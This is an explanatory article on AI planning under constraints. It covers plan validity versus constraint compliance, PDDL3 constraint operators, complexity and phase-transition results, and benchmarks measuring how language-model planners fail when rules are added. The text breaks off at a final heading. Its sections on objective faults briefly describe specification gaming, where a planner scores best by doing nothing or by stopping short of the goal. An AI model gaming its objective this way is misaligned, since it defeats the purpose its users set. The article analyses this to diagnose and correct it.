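# The Tension Between Constraint Satisfaction and Plan Validity in AI Planning

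## What makes a plan valid, and how constraints change the problem

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner takes a description of a situation, a list of actions an agent can perform and a goal, and looks for a series of steps that reaches the goal. Classical planners search through the possible situations, while large language models (LLMs) write the steps out as text. Engineers now use both to direct robots. People often add a constraint on how the goal is reached, for safety or because a user wants it. The planner then sometimes returns a plan that satisfies the constraint but is invalid, either because one of its steps cannot be carried out or because the steps do not reach the goal. The fault may lie in the task, the planner, the scoring or the description of the world, and each needs a different fix.

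*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adds constraints to existing planning tasks, includes an example from BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, doors and objects. The agent's goal is to reach a red ball, and the shortest plan takes four actions and goes through a green door. *LEXICON* then adds three constraints: the agent must never unlock the green door, it must be in room 1 at some point, and at that moment or later a certain purple box must be in room 3. The shortest plan now takes 14 actions and goes through a purple door and a blue door instead. The agent starts in room 1, so it meets the second constraint without acting, but being there triggers the third, so the agent has to move the box.

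### States, actions and plans

A state is everything that is true at one moment, for example that the agent is in room 1, the green door is locked, and the purple box is in room 1. An action turns one state into another. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. To pick up the box, the agent must be facing it, and afterwards the agent is holding it. The goal is a condition on the final state. A plan is a finite sequence of actions proposed to reach the goal. A constraint is an added requirement that rules out some plans that would otherwise be acceptable.

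Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, a project that trains small planning models for robots, write the whole task as P = (S, A, s₀, G, C). S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state, G the goal and C the set of constraints. A plan [a₁, …, aₙ] then faces three tests, in which the sign ⊨ means "satisfies":

- It is executable if sᵢ₋₁ ⊨ Pre(aᵢ) for every i, so that each action's preconditions hold at the moment the agent takes it.
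- It reaches the goal if sₙ ⊨ G.
- It is compliant if (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) ⊨ C.

A plan is valid if it is executable and reaches the goal, whether or not it obeys the constraints. The goal test applies only to the last state, while the compliance test applies to the whole sequence of states, so a plan can pass either test and fail the other. A solution is a plan that is both valid and compliant, and a task with no solution is unsolvable. A verifier is a program that runs a plan on a formal model of the task and reports the first failure.

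Three failed plans for the BabyAI task illustrate these tests. The plan from OpenAI's o3 began by picking up the purple box while the agent was not facing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plan had the agent drop an object while facing a door, although the drop action needs an empty space in front. Both are precondition violations, because the plan attempts an action in a state where it cannot happen. DeepSeek R1's plan violated the condition about the box, the only fault in it that Mantenoglou and colleagues report. If it had no other faults, the plan was valid but not compliant, whereas the other two plans could not be executed to the end.

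Papers use different terms for these cases, which matters when comparing their results. Mantenoglou and colleagues call a plan valid only if it also obeys the constraints. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, call a plan "feasible" if it runs and reaches the goal, and "safe" if it also triggers no danger. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), another paper by the SLoSa group, differs most from the others by calling a plan "unsafe" if it breaks either a safety constraint or an action's requirements. In its standard test problems, most unsafe plans break an action's requirements, so a high "unsafe" rate mostly reflects plans that did not run.

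### Hard rules, soft rules and rules about time

Most planning systems in this field take tasks written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation of the international planning competitions. Its third version added constraints on the states a plan passes through. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) divides these into strong constraints, now more often called hard, and soft ones. A plan that breaks a hard constraint is invalid, while one that breaks only soft constraints remains valid but receives a penalty for each, which the user has fixed in advance. The best plan is the valid one with the lowest total penalty. In one of the paper's examples, three preferences have penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the first and last scores 11 and a plan that breaks the last two scores 6, so the planner should prefer the second plan.

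Goals can also be soft, and whether the planner achieves them then depends on the weights. Suppose a delivery task has a penalty of 5 for leaving the package undelivered, 10 for getting the truck dirty, and 1 for each unit of fuel. The clean road to the customer uses 8 units of fuel, for a total penalty of 8. The muddy short cut uses only 2 units but dirties the truck, for a total of 12. Staying in the depot totals 5, so an optimal planner leaves the truck parked. The truck stays clean only because nothing happened that could have dirtied it, which is called vacuous compliance.

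PDDL3 expresses constraints with a few operators. *Always* requires a condition to hold in every state the plan passes through, as with the locked green door. *Sometime* requires it to hold in at least one state, as with being in room 1. *Sometime-before* takes two conditions and requires that if the first ever becomes true, the second was true in an earlier state. Xu and colleagues use it in a tool-use task, where the robot must have tightened nut 1 before nut 2 is tight. The box condition in BabyAI uses *sometime-after*, which requires the second condition to hold at the same time as the first or later. If the initial state violates no constraint, an empty plan satisfies every *always* and *sometime-before* constraint, since a robot that never touches nut 2 cannot tighten it too early. Only *sometime*, and *sometime-after* once its first condition has occurred, can force the agent to act.

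Gerevini and Long allow some constraints in the general domain description because they are safety or operating rules that are "not physical limitations" but still apply to every plan. On this view, preconditions describe what is physically possible, while constraints describe what is permitted. The distinction is less sharp mathematically. In *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021) rewrite a task with hard constraints as an ordinary task without them. They turn *always* and *sometime-before* into extra preconditions, so an action that would break a constraint, such as unlocking the green door, becomes unavailable. *Sometime* and *sometime-after* become extra goals. The rewritten task has a solution exactly when the original has one.

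Hard constraints of this sort change a problem by removing options along the way or by adding things to achieve. Rewriting the task to include them also makes it harder to tell a broken constraint from an impossible action. LexiCon's verifier runs each plan on the rewritten task, so a plan that unlocks the green door, which a constraint forbids, fails in the same way as a plan that grabs a box from across the room.

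### Plans that break off

The first action in o3's plan is impossible, so the agent never leaves its starting position. The plan kept the green door locked in the one state that occurred. The formal model doesn't determine whether it would have done so later because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the next state is undefined once a precondition fails. Compliance is a property of a complete run of states, which this plan does not produce.

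Part of the difficulty depends on the kind of constraint. Bonassi and colleagues point out that a planner can check *always*, *at-most-once* and *sometime-before* on any unfinished plan, since no later action can undo a violation. A violation before the plan breaks off is therefore conclusive, but the absence of one shows only that the plan has complied so far. A *sometime* constraint is satisfied once its condition has held, whatever follows. If the condition has not yet held, the missing steps might have satisfied it.

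Researchers follow different conventions for judging the safety of a plan that stops partway through, so the same plan can count as safe, unsafe or neither. *SLoSa* (Xu and colleagues) assesses safety only after the whole plan has run. Zhang and colleagues set the missing preconditions to true and continue the plan. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores the steps that the agent did execute.

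### Three claims under one word

"Trade-off" is the usual word for what lies between safety and getting the job done, and it covers three claims that need different evidence.

The strongest effect a constraint can have is to leave no valid plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with toy blocks. A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to reverse the order of the red and blue blocks. Without constraints, this takes four actions. If no stack may be more than one block high, no plan exists, because the goal is itself a stack of two.

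A milder claim is that solutions remain but take more actions. With the same blocks, if the arm must move the yellow block immediately after the red one, the shortest plan grows from four actions to six. In BabyAI it grew from four to 14. Zhang and colleagues measure this increase across more than 12,000 robot tasks by subtracting the number of actions in an unsafe reference plan from the number in a safe one. A typical task takes about five actions, and safety adds one. In some tasks the difference is negative. For example, serving food that is already warm is both safer and shorter than reheating it. A constraint still cannot shorten the best plan, because every solution to the constrained task is also a valid plan for the unconstrained one. The unsafe reference plan in such a case was therefore not the shortest available.

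The remaining claim is that a particular planner produces fewer valid plans when pushed to comply with constraints. Lu and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 161 simulated household tasks. Prompting the models to identify hazards first and plan around them improved safety by 9.3% on average and lowered the task completion rate by 9.4%. For every task, human annotators had already run a reference plan in the simulator that reached the goal and dealt with all the risks, so the tasks themselves did not force this trade-off.

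Even the fall in completed tasks is ambiguous, because it combines changes in the number of safe plans with the loss of unsafe plans that the rule was meant to eliminate. Under the hazard prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's completion rate fell from 66.5% to 49.1%, but the share of tasks it completed safely rose slightly, from 27.3% to 29.8%. InternVL3-8B's completion rate fell from 44.1% to 18.0%, and its safe completions also fell, from 19.9% to 10.6%. Such a loss of safe completions is not inevitable. *CAPSafe* (2026), another household benchmark, reports that showing models examples of safe plans consistently raised the rate of safely completed tasks.

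The claims about missing plans and costlier plans are facts about the task, so a better planner cannot change them. The claim about a given planner's output describes only that planner, under that prompt or training, and may not hold for the next model.

### Five causes of a compliant plan that does not work

A planner can return a plan that appears to break no rules but fails to run or to reach the goal. Such a failure has at least five possible causes, and each leaves different evidence.

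**No solution exists.** Only a proof, or a complete planner that has exhausted the possibilities, can establish this. (A planner is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists, given enough time, and sound if it returns only solutions.) The old River Crossing puzzle provides an example of such a proof. In the version AI researchers use, pairs of an actor and an agent must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Without this rule, a two-seat boat can carry any number of pairs across, but with it, even a three-seat boat can carry at most five.

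*River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves limits of this kind for the closely related missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle by mapping which states connect to which. With four missionaries, four cannibals and a two-seat boat, there are 26 permitted states. Four have no moves in or out, and the other 22 form two unconnected groups of 11. The start is in one group and the finish is in the other, so no sequence of moves joins them. When a planner runs out of time, however, a solution may still exist. In *SLoSa*, Xu and colleagues gave two classical planners 300 seconds per problem, and time ran out on many of the larger block-stacking problems.

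**The planner has hit a capability limit.** Here a solution exists and the objective favours it, but the planner fails to find it. The clearest sign is that a complete planner solves the same task. LexiCon includes this check, since its generator keeps every task solvable and a classical planner finds the optimal plan before any LLM is given the problem. Another sign is that the failure goes away with more search or with feedback. *Prime the search* (2025) starts a tree search from robot plans in which an LLM has overlooked a precondition. In one case, the LLM's plan put a plate behind a closed door, and the search found that the robot should open the door first.

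Longer reasoning can do the same, though not reliably. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with and without its reasoning mode and found that reasoning raised the share of feasible plans by 47.8 percentage points, to 99.3%. Two Qwen3 models got worse with reasoning on, by 9.2 and 21.8 points. So if a model improves with more computation, that is good evidence of a capability limit, but if it does not improve, a capability limit is still possible because the model may have produced more text without searching more.

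**The objective is at fault.** An objective design fault exists when the score or reward ranks a plan that is not a solution above one that is. The parked delivery truck is a pure case. A more powerful planner would not help, because the planner has already found the best-scoring plan. The test for this fault is to change the score while keeping the planner and the task the same. If the penalty for an undelivered package rises from 5 to 50, the clean road, at 8, becomes the best choice. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose behind it.

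Changing a model's training examples gives a related but less direct test. Xu and colleagues trained the same small model on data sets of equal size. After training on plans for unconstrained tasks, 17.5% of its plans ran and reached the goal, and four in five of those broke a constraint. After training on tasks in which the constraint ruled out the obvious plan, 59.5% ran and reached the goal, and under 1% of those broke one. The model size and test problems were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the earlier failures.

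**The model does not match the world.** A verifier checks a plan against a description of the world, and if that description is wrong, a plan can pass the check and still fail when executed. In the *SLoSa* experiments on a desktop robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 of 30 block-stacking plans from the fully trained planner, and the arm completed 14. In the other five cases, the arm placed blocks too imprecisely or the stack grew taller than it could reach. The constraints can also be wrong. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) warns that a wrong or incomplete choice of constraints can make a plan inadequate as well as unsafe, so its inspection step deletes rules that do not apply and adds missing ones.

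Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, show formally why such a mismatch tends to undermine a plan's validity before its compliance with constraints. Their software controls a simulated repair rover on the Moon and lets it take an irreversible action only after measurements have confirmed every precondition. They prove that, given sound measurements, no irreversible action ever runs on a false precondition, whatever plan the LLM proposes. Their proof that missions end in success or a justified halt also assumes that the planner is complete, that a workable plan exists at every stage, and that actions have some chance of working when their stated preconditions hold. A breaker that keeps tripping because of a hidden faulty module violates the last assumption. The completion guarantee then no longer applies, but the safety guarantee still does, because the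 rover can always decline to act.

**Sometimes the failure is an artefact of scoring.** The plan, or the refusal to give one, was right but was marked wrong. If reading the same output differently changes the verdict, the fault lies in the scoring. Before any training, 98.5% of the outputs of the smallest model in *SLoSa* failed because the verifier could not parse them or because they named actions or objects that do not exist. These failures are little evidence of whether the model could plan. LexiCon is more forgiving and replaces a misspelt action with the closest real one. This rescues plans with typing errors, but it could in principle also turn a wrong action into a right one.

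These causes can occur together in a single experiment. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on River Crossing, including cases with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that those cases have no solution and that the automatic marking had counted them as model failures. Apple's researchers then restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, but replied that most models already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable case that takes 11 moves.

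*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, and did worst with five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of moves work. The original result therefore combined an impossible task, a scoring artefact and a real capability limit, and separating them required checking which cases were solvable.

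A planner's limited capability can also interact with its training objective. In the reward that Xu and colleagues use for training, a solution receives 1. A plan that stays safe but misses the goal receives between −0.3 and −0.1, and a plan that runs but breaks a constraint receives between −0.6 and −0.4, even if it reaches the goal. The solution receives the highest reward, so the objective is not strictly at fault. But a planner too weak to find the solution still scores higher by safely stopping short of the goal than by reaching it with a violation, and training may teach it to stop short. A stronger search would remove that failure, and ranking the failures differently might too, so the success of one remedy does not rule out the other factor as a contributing cause.

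## What theory says about adding constraints to a search

### Fewer plans to choose from

Let V be the set of valid plans for a task and S the set of solutions. Every solution is a valid plan, so S is a subset of V, and the lowest-cost plan in S cannot cost less than the lowest-cost plan in V. Adding a constraint leaves a subset of S, so the lowest achievable cost can stay the same or rise but never fall. S may also become empty.

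The best cost rises only if the constraint rules out every plan that achieves it. The generator in LexiCon, the benchmark behind the BabyAI example, looks for such constraints by testing candidate conditions against the shortest unconstrained plan. Mantenoglou and colleagues explain that "the green door stays locked" qualifies because the four-action plan unlocks that door. A rule keeping a certain ball in room 3 does not qualify, because the ball never leaves that room in the plan. Users can also give the generator basic facts, such as that no door is both locked and unlocked. It then avoids requiring that a door always stay locked and also be unlocked at some point, which would leave S empty.

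The subset argument covers only requirements that filter an existing set of plans. Huang and colleagues also count a sentence as a constraint if it changes the starting state or the goal. In their toy-block example, a sentence that puts all three blocks on the table at the start reduces the shortest plan from four actions to two. The plan is shorter because the sentence replaces the task with a different one, which has its own V.

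### What a sound planner returns

The subset argument is about which plans exist, not which plan a planner returns. A sound planner returns only solutions, so it never returns an invalid plan, however many constraints are added to the task. It may instead return a higher-cost plan or no plan at all. If no solutions remain, a sound planner that is also complete will eventually report that S is empty.

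Many useful methods are sound but not complete. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) describes several for the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. One family, local search, guesses a value for every variable and then flips the values one at a time, usually choosing the flip that leaves the fewest conditions unsatisfied. Every variable has a value throughout the search, but the assignment is wrong until the program finds a solution. If the program runs out of flips, it discards the assignment and reports failure. That failure doesn't show whether a solution exists, but the program has not presented an incorrect assignment as a solution.

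Without that final check, the same search would return plans that nearly work. Asking a language model for a plan is much like running this unchecked search, since the model can always produce text and nothing tests it unless someone adds a verifier.

If S is empty but V is not, a planner that must return a plan can return either a valid plan that breaks the constraint or a compliant plan that fails to run or misses the goal. The constraint alone does not determine which kind of near miss it returns. That depends on how the planner ranks the two failures, for instance through penalty weights. Standard local search counts broken conditions and weights them all equally.

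### Planning is hard before anyone adds a rule

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a basic version of classical planning in which a state is a list of conditions, each true or false. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. He proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes.

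Planning needs so little memory because a program can check for a plan by repeatedly splitting it in half. To check whether state A can reach state B in at most N steps, the program tries every state M as a halfway point and checks whether A can reach M in half the steps and M can reach B in the other half. It keeps halving until each check concerns a single action. With 20 conditions there are about a million states, so no plan needs more than about a million steps, and 20 halvings reduce that to one. The program has to remember only about 20 halfway points at a time, though it may run for an extremely long time. Conversely, Bylander showed that planning actions can imitate the steps of any computer with similarly limited memory, so a fast method for all planning tasks would also solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

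Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects. If actions have no preconditions, it takes only polynomial time. The need to ensure that each action can be executed is thus a large part of what makes planning hard, with or without safety rules.

Planning is also easy if every action has only positive preconditions and a single effect, a class that includes a slightly modified blocks world. In that world, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. A constraint can rule out this method. For example, some LexiCon tasks forbid putting certain blocks on the table, so the planner has to find another order of moves.

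Adding rules about a plan's whole course leaves planning in the same worst-case complexity class. Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what is always or eventually true. PDDL3's operators are a small part of LTL. Bonassi and colleagues compare their method with one by Torres and Baier from 2015, which turns an LTL goal into an ordinary goal about the final state in polynomial time. The new task is only polynomially larger, so Bylander's memory bound still applies. Planning without constraints is the special case with no rules, so constrained planning cannot be easier in general. These results concern the hardest tasks in each family and don't show whether a given rule slows down a given task.

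### Turning a rule into bookkeeping

TCORE, the translation program by Bonassi and colleagues, enforces constraints through simple additions to the planning problem. For each action, it works out what would have to be true beforehand for the action to break a constraint, and adds the opposite as a precondition. Some constraints depend on the past, which an ordinary state does not record, so TCORE also adds facts to track it. A "seen" fact records that a condition has held at least once, and a "hold" fact records that a requirement is currently met.

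Suppose a rule requires a robot to tighten nut 1 before nut 2. TCORE adds the fact *seen-nut-1-tight*, which is false at the start. Tightening nut 1 makes the fact true, and the fact becomes a precondition for tightening nut 2. It stays true even if the robot later loosens nut 1, because the rule requires only that nut 1 was tight at some earlier point.

The BabyAI rule that sends the purple box to room 3 once the agent has been in room 1 needs a fact that can switch back. If *hold-box* is the added fact, it changes like this:

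| Moment | Agent in room 1 | Box in room 3 | *hold-box* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | false |
| Agent carries the box out of room 1 | no | no | false |
| Agent drops the box in room 3 | no | yes | true |
| Agent takes the box out of room 3 | no | no | true |
| Agent goes back to room 1 without returning the box | yes | no | false |

The new goal is to reach the red ball with *hold-box* true. The rule about the green door needs no added fact.

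Because the rewritten task has a solution exactly when the original does, any sound and complete classical planner becomes a sound and complete planner for constrained tasks. But the rewritten task can be large, because TCORE first writes out every action for every combination of objects. On some large delivery problems, it did not finish this step. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) have since designed two compilers that skip this step and proved them correct.

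### When a constraint makes the search faster

A rule that forbids actions can make a search smaller or larger, because it leaves fewer actions to try at each step but may lengthen the shortest plan. Suppose a planner has ten possible actions at each step and the shortest plan has four steps. A blind search may have to look at 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences. If a rule removes half the actions at each step and a four-step plan is still possible, the number falls to 5⁴ = 625. If the shortest plan left has six steps, the number rises to 5⁶ = 15,625.

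Robot planners add constraints for this reason. Task-and-motion planners choose a sequence of actions and then look for arm movements to carry them out, and the second step often fails because something is in the way. *CaStL* (Guo, Kingston and Kavraki, 2024) describes how such planners block actions in certain states to focus on action sequences that are more likely to be feasible. In one of the paper's scenes, the robot cannot grasp a red block until it has moved a neighbouring pair of blocks, so forbidding the grasp before then makes the remaining plans more likely to work. A safety rule also removes plans that would have worked, but both kinds of constraint help the search by leaving fewer plans to consider.

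A planner's performance also depends on the kind of constraint. Bonassi and colleagues found that two planners with built-in support for PDDL3 did poorly when constraints required the plan to meet some condition along the way, and better when constraints only prohibited things. One of them, OPTIC, solved 89 of 90 problems in a domain with only prohibitions.

### Hardest in the middle

3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many small conditions at once, is the easiest place to study how tightly constrained a problem is and how hard it is to solve. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a group ordering food. Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, and he is content if the order meets at least one of these preferences. Only one of the eight possible combinations of these dishes, pie alone, disappoints him.

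Each diner with three preferences therefore rules out one eighth of all possible orders. With ten dishes there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 orders, and m randomly chosen diners leave 1,024 × (7/8)ᵐ of them on average. Twenty diners leave about 71 acceptable orders, 43 leave about three, and 80 leave 0.02, so most groups of 80 have no order that satisfies everyone. Researchers measure tightness by the number of diners (clauses) per dish (variable). In large random puzzles, the share that can be solved drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none around a ratio of 4.27.

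*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) showed that the hardest cases of several such problems, including map-colouring and route-finding puzzles, lie near the point where solutions disappear, so solving time does not simply rise with the ratio. With few conditions, almost any line of search leads to a solution, and with many, each wrong choice soon leads to a contradiction and the search can drop it. Near the boundary, many partial solutions fail only when almost complete, so the program repeatedly builds most of an answer and then has to undo it.

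Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, tested how adding constraints affects difficulty on random 3-SAT, using a standard method that sets variables one by one and backtracks after a contradiction. In Cook and Mitchell's account of those experiments, most problems with fewer than three clauses per variable took very little time. The average difficulty was much higher between three and six clauses per variable, then fell above six, but not to the level seen below three.

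Cheeseman and colleagues found the same peak in difficulty when they built every problem to have a solution, as LexiCon does with its tasks, so the pattern does not come only from mixing solvable problems with unsolvable ones. However, Gent and Walsh (1994) found that in regions where most satisfiability problems are easy, a few are extraordinarily hard.

Planning shows at least half of this pattern. In *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, Rintanen (2004) generated random planning tasks with 20 true-or-false conditions and varied the number of available actions. Having fewer actions makes a task tighter, much as compiling a prohibition into a task does by removing actions. Tasks with plenty of actions were easy, and difficulty peaked at roughly 2 to 2.5 actions per condition, depending on how he generated the tasks. It is less certain that the tightest tasks are also easy, because below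 2 actions per condition he found no solvable tasks to time, and none of the three planners he compared had an effective general way to show that a task was unsolvable. He presumed that most such tasks would be easy to rule out.

### Language models on the same test

Hazra and colleagues gave language models about 5,000 3-SAT puzzles with up to ten variables, at clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11. The models had to find a solution or report that there was none. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios but fell to about 10% accuracy in the hard region between them. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, also did worse in the hard region, but it still scored higher there than the other models did in the easy regions.

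The transcripts suggest that this is because GPT-4o did not revisit its earlier choices, whereas R1 searched more like a conventional solver, tracing contradictions to an earlier choice and trying the alternative. R1 still made mistakes, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses, and it often stopped before finishing the search.

All of these puzzles are small. Ten variables allow 1,024 combinations, which a simple program can check in a fraction of a second. When GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate the menu into a formula and pass it to a conventional solver, accuracy was close to 100% at every ratio. In the terms used here, the collapse to 10% was a capability limit. The scores also come from models from early 2025 or before, so they are less likely to last than the shape of the curve.

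The recovery at the tight end should be interpreted cautiously, because nearly all the puzzles there have no solution. A model that answers "impossible" whenever it sees a long list of diners will usually be right, and Hazra and colleagues suspect that models use length as a cue. When they looked only at solvable puzzles, where that guess is always wrong, every model except R1 did worse as the share of possible orders that worked got smaller. A model that doesn't backtrack benefits little from contradictions that appear early, so tight but solvable tasks may stay hard for it.

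For a planner that searches systematically, theory predicts that difficulty rises with tightness, peaks, and then falls. A benchmark that adds a few constraints to loose tasks would cover only the rise, so steadily falling scores on it would not show that scores keep falling as tasks get tighter. The number of constraints is also a poor measure of tightness, because a constraint can rule out anything from no plans, if it is redundant, to all of them. Safety rules that people write for kitchens or warehouses are not random clauses, so the location of the peak, 4.27 or 2.5, does not carry over to them.

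### The argument for a general trade-off

The claim that constraints and validity pull against each other in general can be set out in four premises:

1. A constraint removes valid plans from consideration and adds none. This is true of any rule that only filters plans.
2. The best remaining plan therefore costs at least as much as before, and there may be no plan left. This follows from the first premise.
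3. A solution can be harder to find after the constraint than before. This is true of some tasks. For others the constraint makes the search shorter.
4. A planner that does not find a solution returns a compliant plan that does not work. **This premise fails.**

A sound planner returns nothing in that case. An unsound one might return a broken plan, but it might also return a working plan that breaks the rule, as DeepSeek R1 apparently did in the BabyAI task. Getting from "no solution found" to "compliant but invalid" requires an extra assumption about how the planner was built, trained or scored. The argument may then describe a particular system very well, but it no longer applies to constrained search in general.

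However, soundness and completeness are guarantees about a planner with unlimited time, which no real planner has. Bylander remarks that neither intelligent creatures nor robots have time for intractable computations. With a deadline, even a complete planner sometimes fails to find a solution that exists. If a constraint makes it fail more often, whoever runs it does face a trade-off between imposing the constraint and getting a plan.

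Experiments by Bonassi and colleagues show that this kind of loss happens in practice. They built 416 constrained problems from existing plans, so every problem had a solution. With 30 minutes per problem, the best of six systems still failed to solve 105. When a sound planner runs out of time, it returns no plan. It returns an invalid one only if someone has set it to output whatever it has so far.

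The size of the loss also depends heavily on the method. Three of the six systems translated the constraints into an ordinary planning task and then ran the same classical planner, LAMA. With the polynomial-time translation by Torres and Baier, LAMA solved 19 of the 416 problems. With an older translation that can grow exponentially in the worst case, it solved 235, and with TCORE it solved 311. The constraints and the time limit were the same each time, so the gap between 19 and 311 comes from the translation.

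## Experiments that add constraints to solvable planning tasks

To rule out unsolvable tasks as the cause of failure, several research groups have taken planning tasks that a conventional program can solve, added constraints, and measured how often language models still find a working plan. Scores usually fall, often by half or more. The reason is less clear, because a constraint tends to lengthen both the correct plan and the instructions the model has to read.

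### From one constraint to ten

LexiCon's constraints rule out the shortest unconstrained plan but always leave a solution. The generator drops any constraint that repeats one it has already chosen. A classical planner then finds the length of the shortest solution, and templates turn the task into English for the language models.

The five environments are BabyAI, Blocksworld, Logistics, Sokoban and AlfWorld. Blocksworld involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and a constraint might put one airport off limits. Sokoban involves moving boxes onto marked squares, and AlfWorld involves household chores such as washing and slicing an apple.

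Mantenoglou and colleagues tested five models that reason at length before answering (GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) and four that do not. They asked every model for the shortest plan and used 30 problems per environment for each number of constraints (one, three, five, seven and ten).

In Blocksworld, o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of the problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Each level had 30 problems, so o3 solved 14 fewer with three constraints than with one, but only one fewer with five than with three. A plan with even one wasted step counted as a failure in these figures. When any valid plan that satisfied the constraints counted as a success, most models still failed on most problems with ten constraints. The four models without the reasoning step never found a shortest plan for a problem with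 more than one constraint.

Badly formatted answers explain some of the decline, but not o3's. In Sokoban, LexiCon had to replace unreadable actions in 36% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plans when tasks had one constraint and in 96% when they had ten, so Claude's score there partly depends on how well the replacements matched the intended actions. In Blocksworld, LexiCon could parse every o3 plan as written at one, five and ten constraints.

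Of the three failed BabyAI plans described earlier, two broke preconditions and one ignored a constraint. Mantenoglou and colleagues give these as examples and do not count how often each type of error occurs. Precondition errors are also common in tasks with no added constraints. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) found in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* that 58.3% of invalid plans for ordinary tasks failed at the first action. The models' plans averaged 3.55 executable actions, while the shortest correct plans averaged 9.47. In BabyAI, the constraint meant that o3 had to move a box, and o3 then made the kind of mistake that language models also make without constraints. A constraint can therefore lower a model's score just by adding steps where the model may make a mistake.

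### One added sentence

CoPE, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues that includes the toy-block examples, makes a smaller change by adding one handwritten sentence, averaging 16 words, to a task. The sentence may change the starting state or the goal, or it may restrict the actions or the states the plan passes through. The rule about moving the yellow block straight after the red one restricts actions, and the limit on the height of stacks restricts states. The tasks come from BlocksWorld, with 2 to 15 blocks, and CoinCollector, in which an agent searches a house of 3 to 11 rooms for a coin. Each domain has 100 constraints, and the main tests pair each constraint with a single problem.

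Huang and colleagues tested the models on direct planning, where the model writes the list of actions itself, and on translation, where it describes the task in a formal language such as PDDL and a conventional solver finds the plan. They also made two harder versions of BlocksWorld, one with 50 blocks and one that replaces every meaningful name with a label such as "object1" or "action3", so that a model can't rely on having seen the puzzle before. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for two of the stronger models.

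| BlocksWorld test | Gemini-3-Flash, no constraint | Gemini-3-Flash, constraint | DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking), no constraint | DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking), constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, direct planning | 98 | 59 | 92 | 48 |
| Standard, translation to PDDL | 97 | 60 | 65 | 39 |
| 50 blocks, direct planning | 97 | 42 | 68 | 25 |
| 50 blocks, translation to PDDL | 72 | 29 | 29 | 18 |
| Renamed, direct planning | 88 | 25 | 33 | 12 |
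| Renamed, translation to PDDL | 100 | 31 | 100 | 30 |

When the language model translates the task and a solver searches for the plan, a longer plan makes no extra work for the model. Yet DeepSeek's score on the renamed tasks fell from 100% to 30% when it also had to translate one constraint. Most of that loss must come from errors in expressing the constraint, not from longer plans. Gemini's score on the same tasks rose from 31% to 55% when it first translated the task without the constraint and then edited the result to include it.

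When planning directly, models ignored the constraint, broke preconditions or offered a plan when none existed. Their translations contained syntax errors or lacked a fact that the solver needed to track the constraint. Models generally did worse with PDDL3, which has special notation for constraints, than with ordinary PDDL. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen less PDDL3 in training.

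Unlike LexiCon, CoPE includes some unsolvable tasks, such as the one with the height limit. Its score is the percentage of plans that pass a verifier, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether a model gets credit for correctly answering that no plan exists. If it gets none, the unsolvable tasks lower every score in the constrained columns.

The published scores cap how many constrained tasks could lack a solution. With its best method, Gemini-3-Flash produced correct plans for 76 of the 100 constrained BlocksWorld tasks, so at most 24 lack a solution. In direct planning it failed on 41, so at least 17 of those were solvable. The cap is looser for CoinCollector, where the best score with constraints was 62%, so up to 38 tasks could lack a solution. That would be enough to account for Gemini's entire fall from 93% to 57% in direct planning.

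### Plans that obey and still fail

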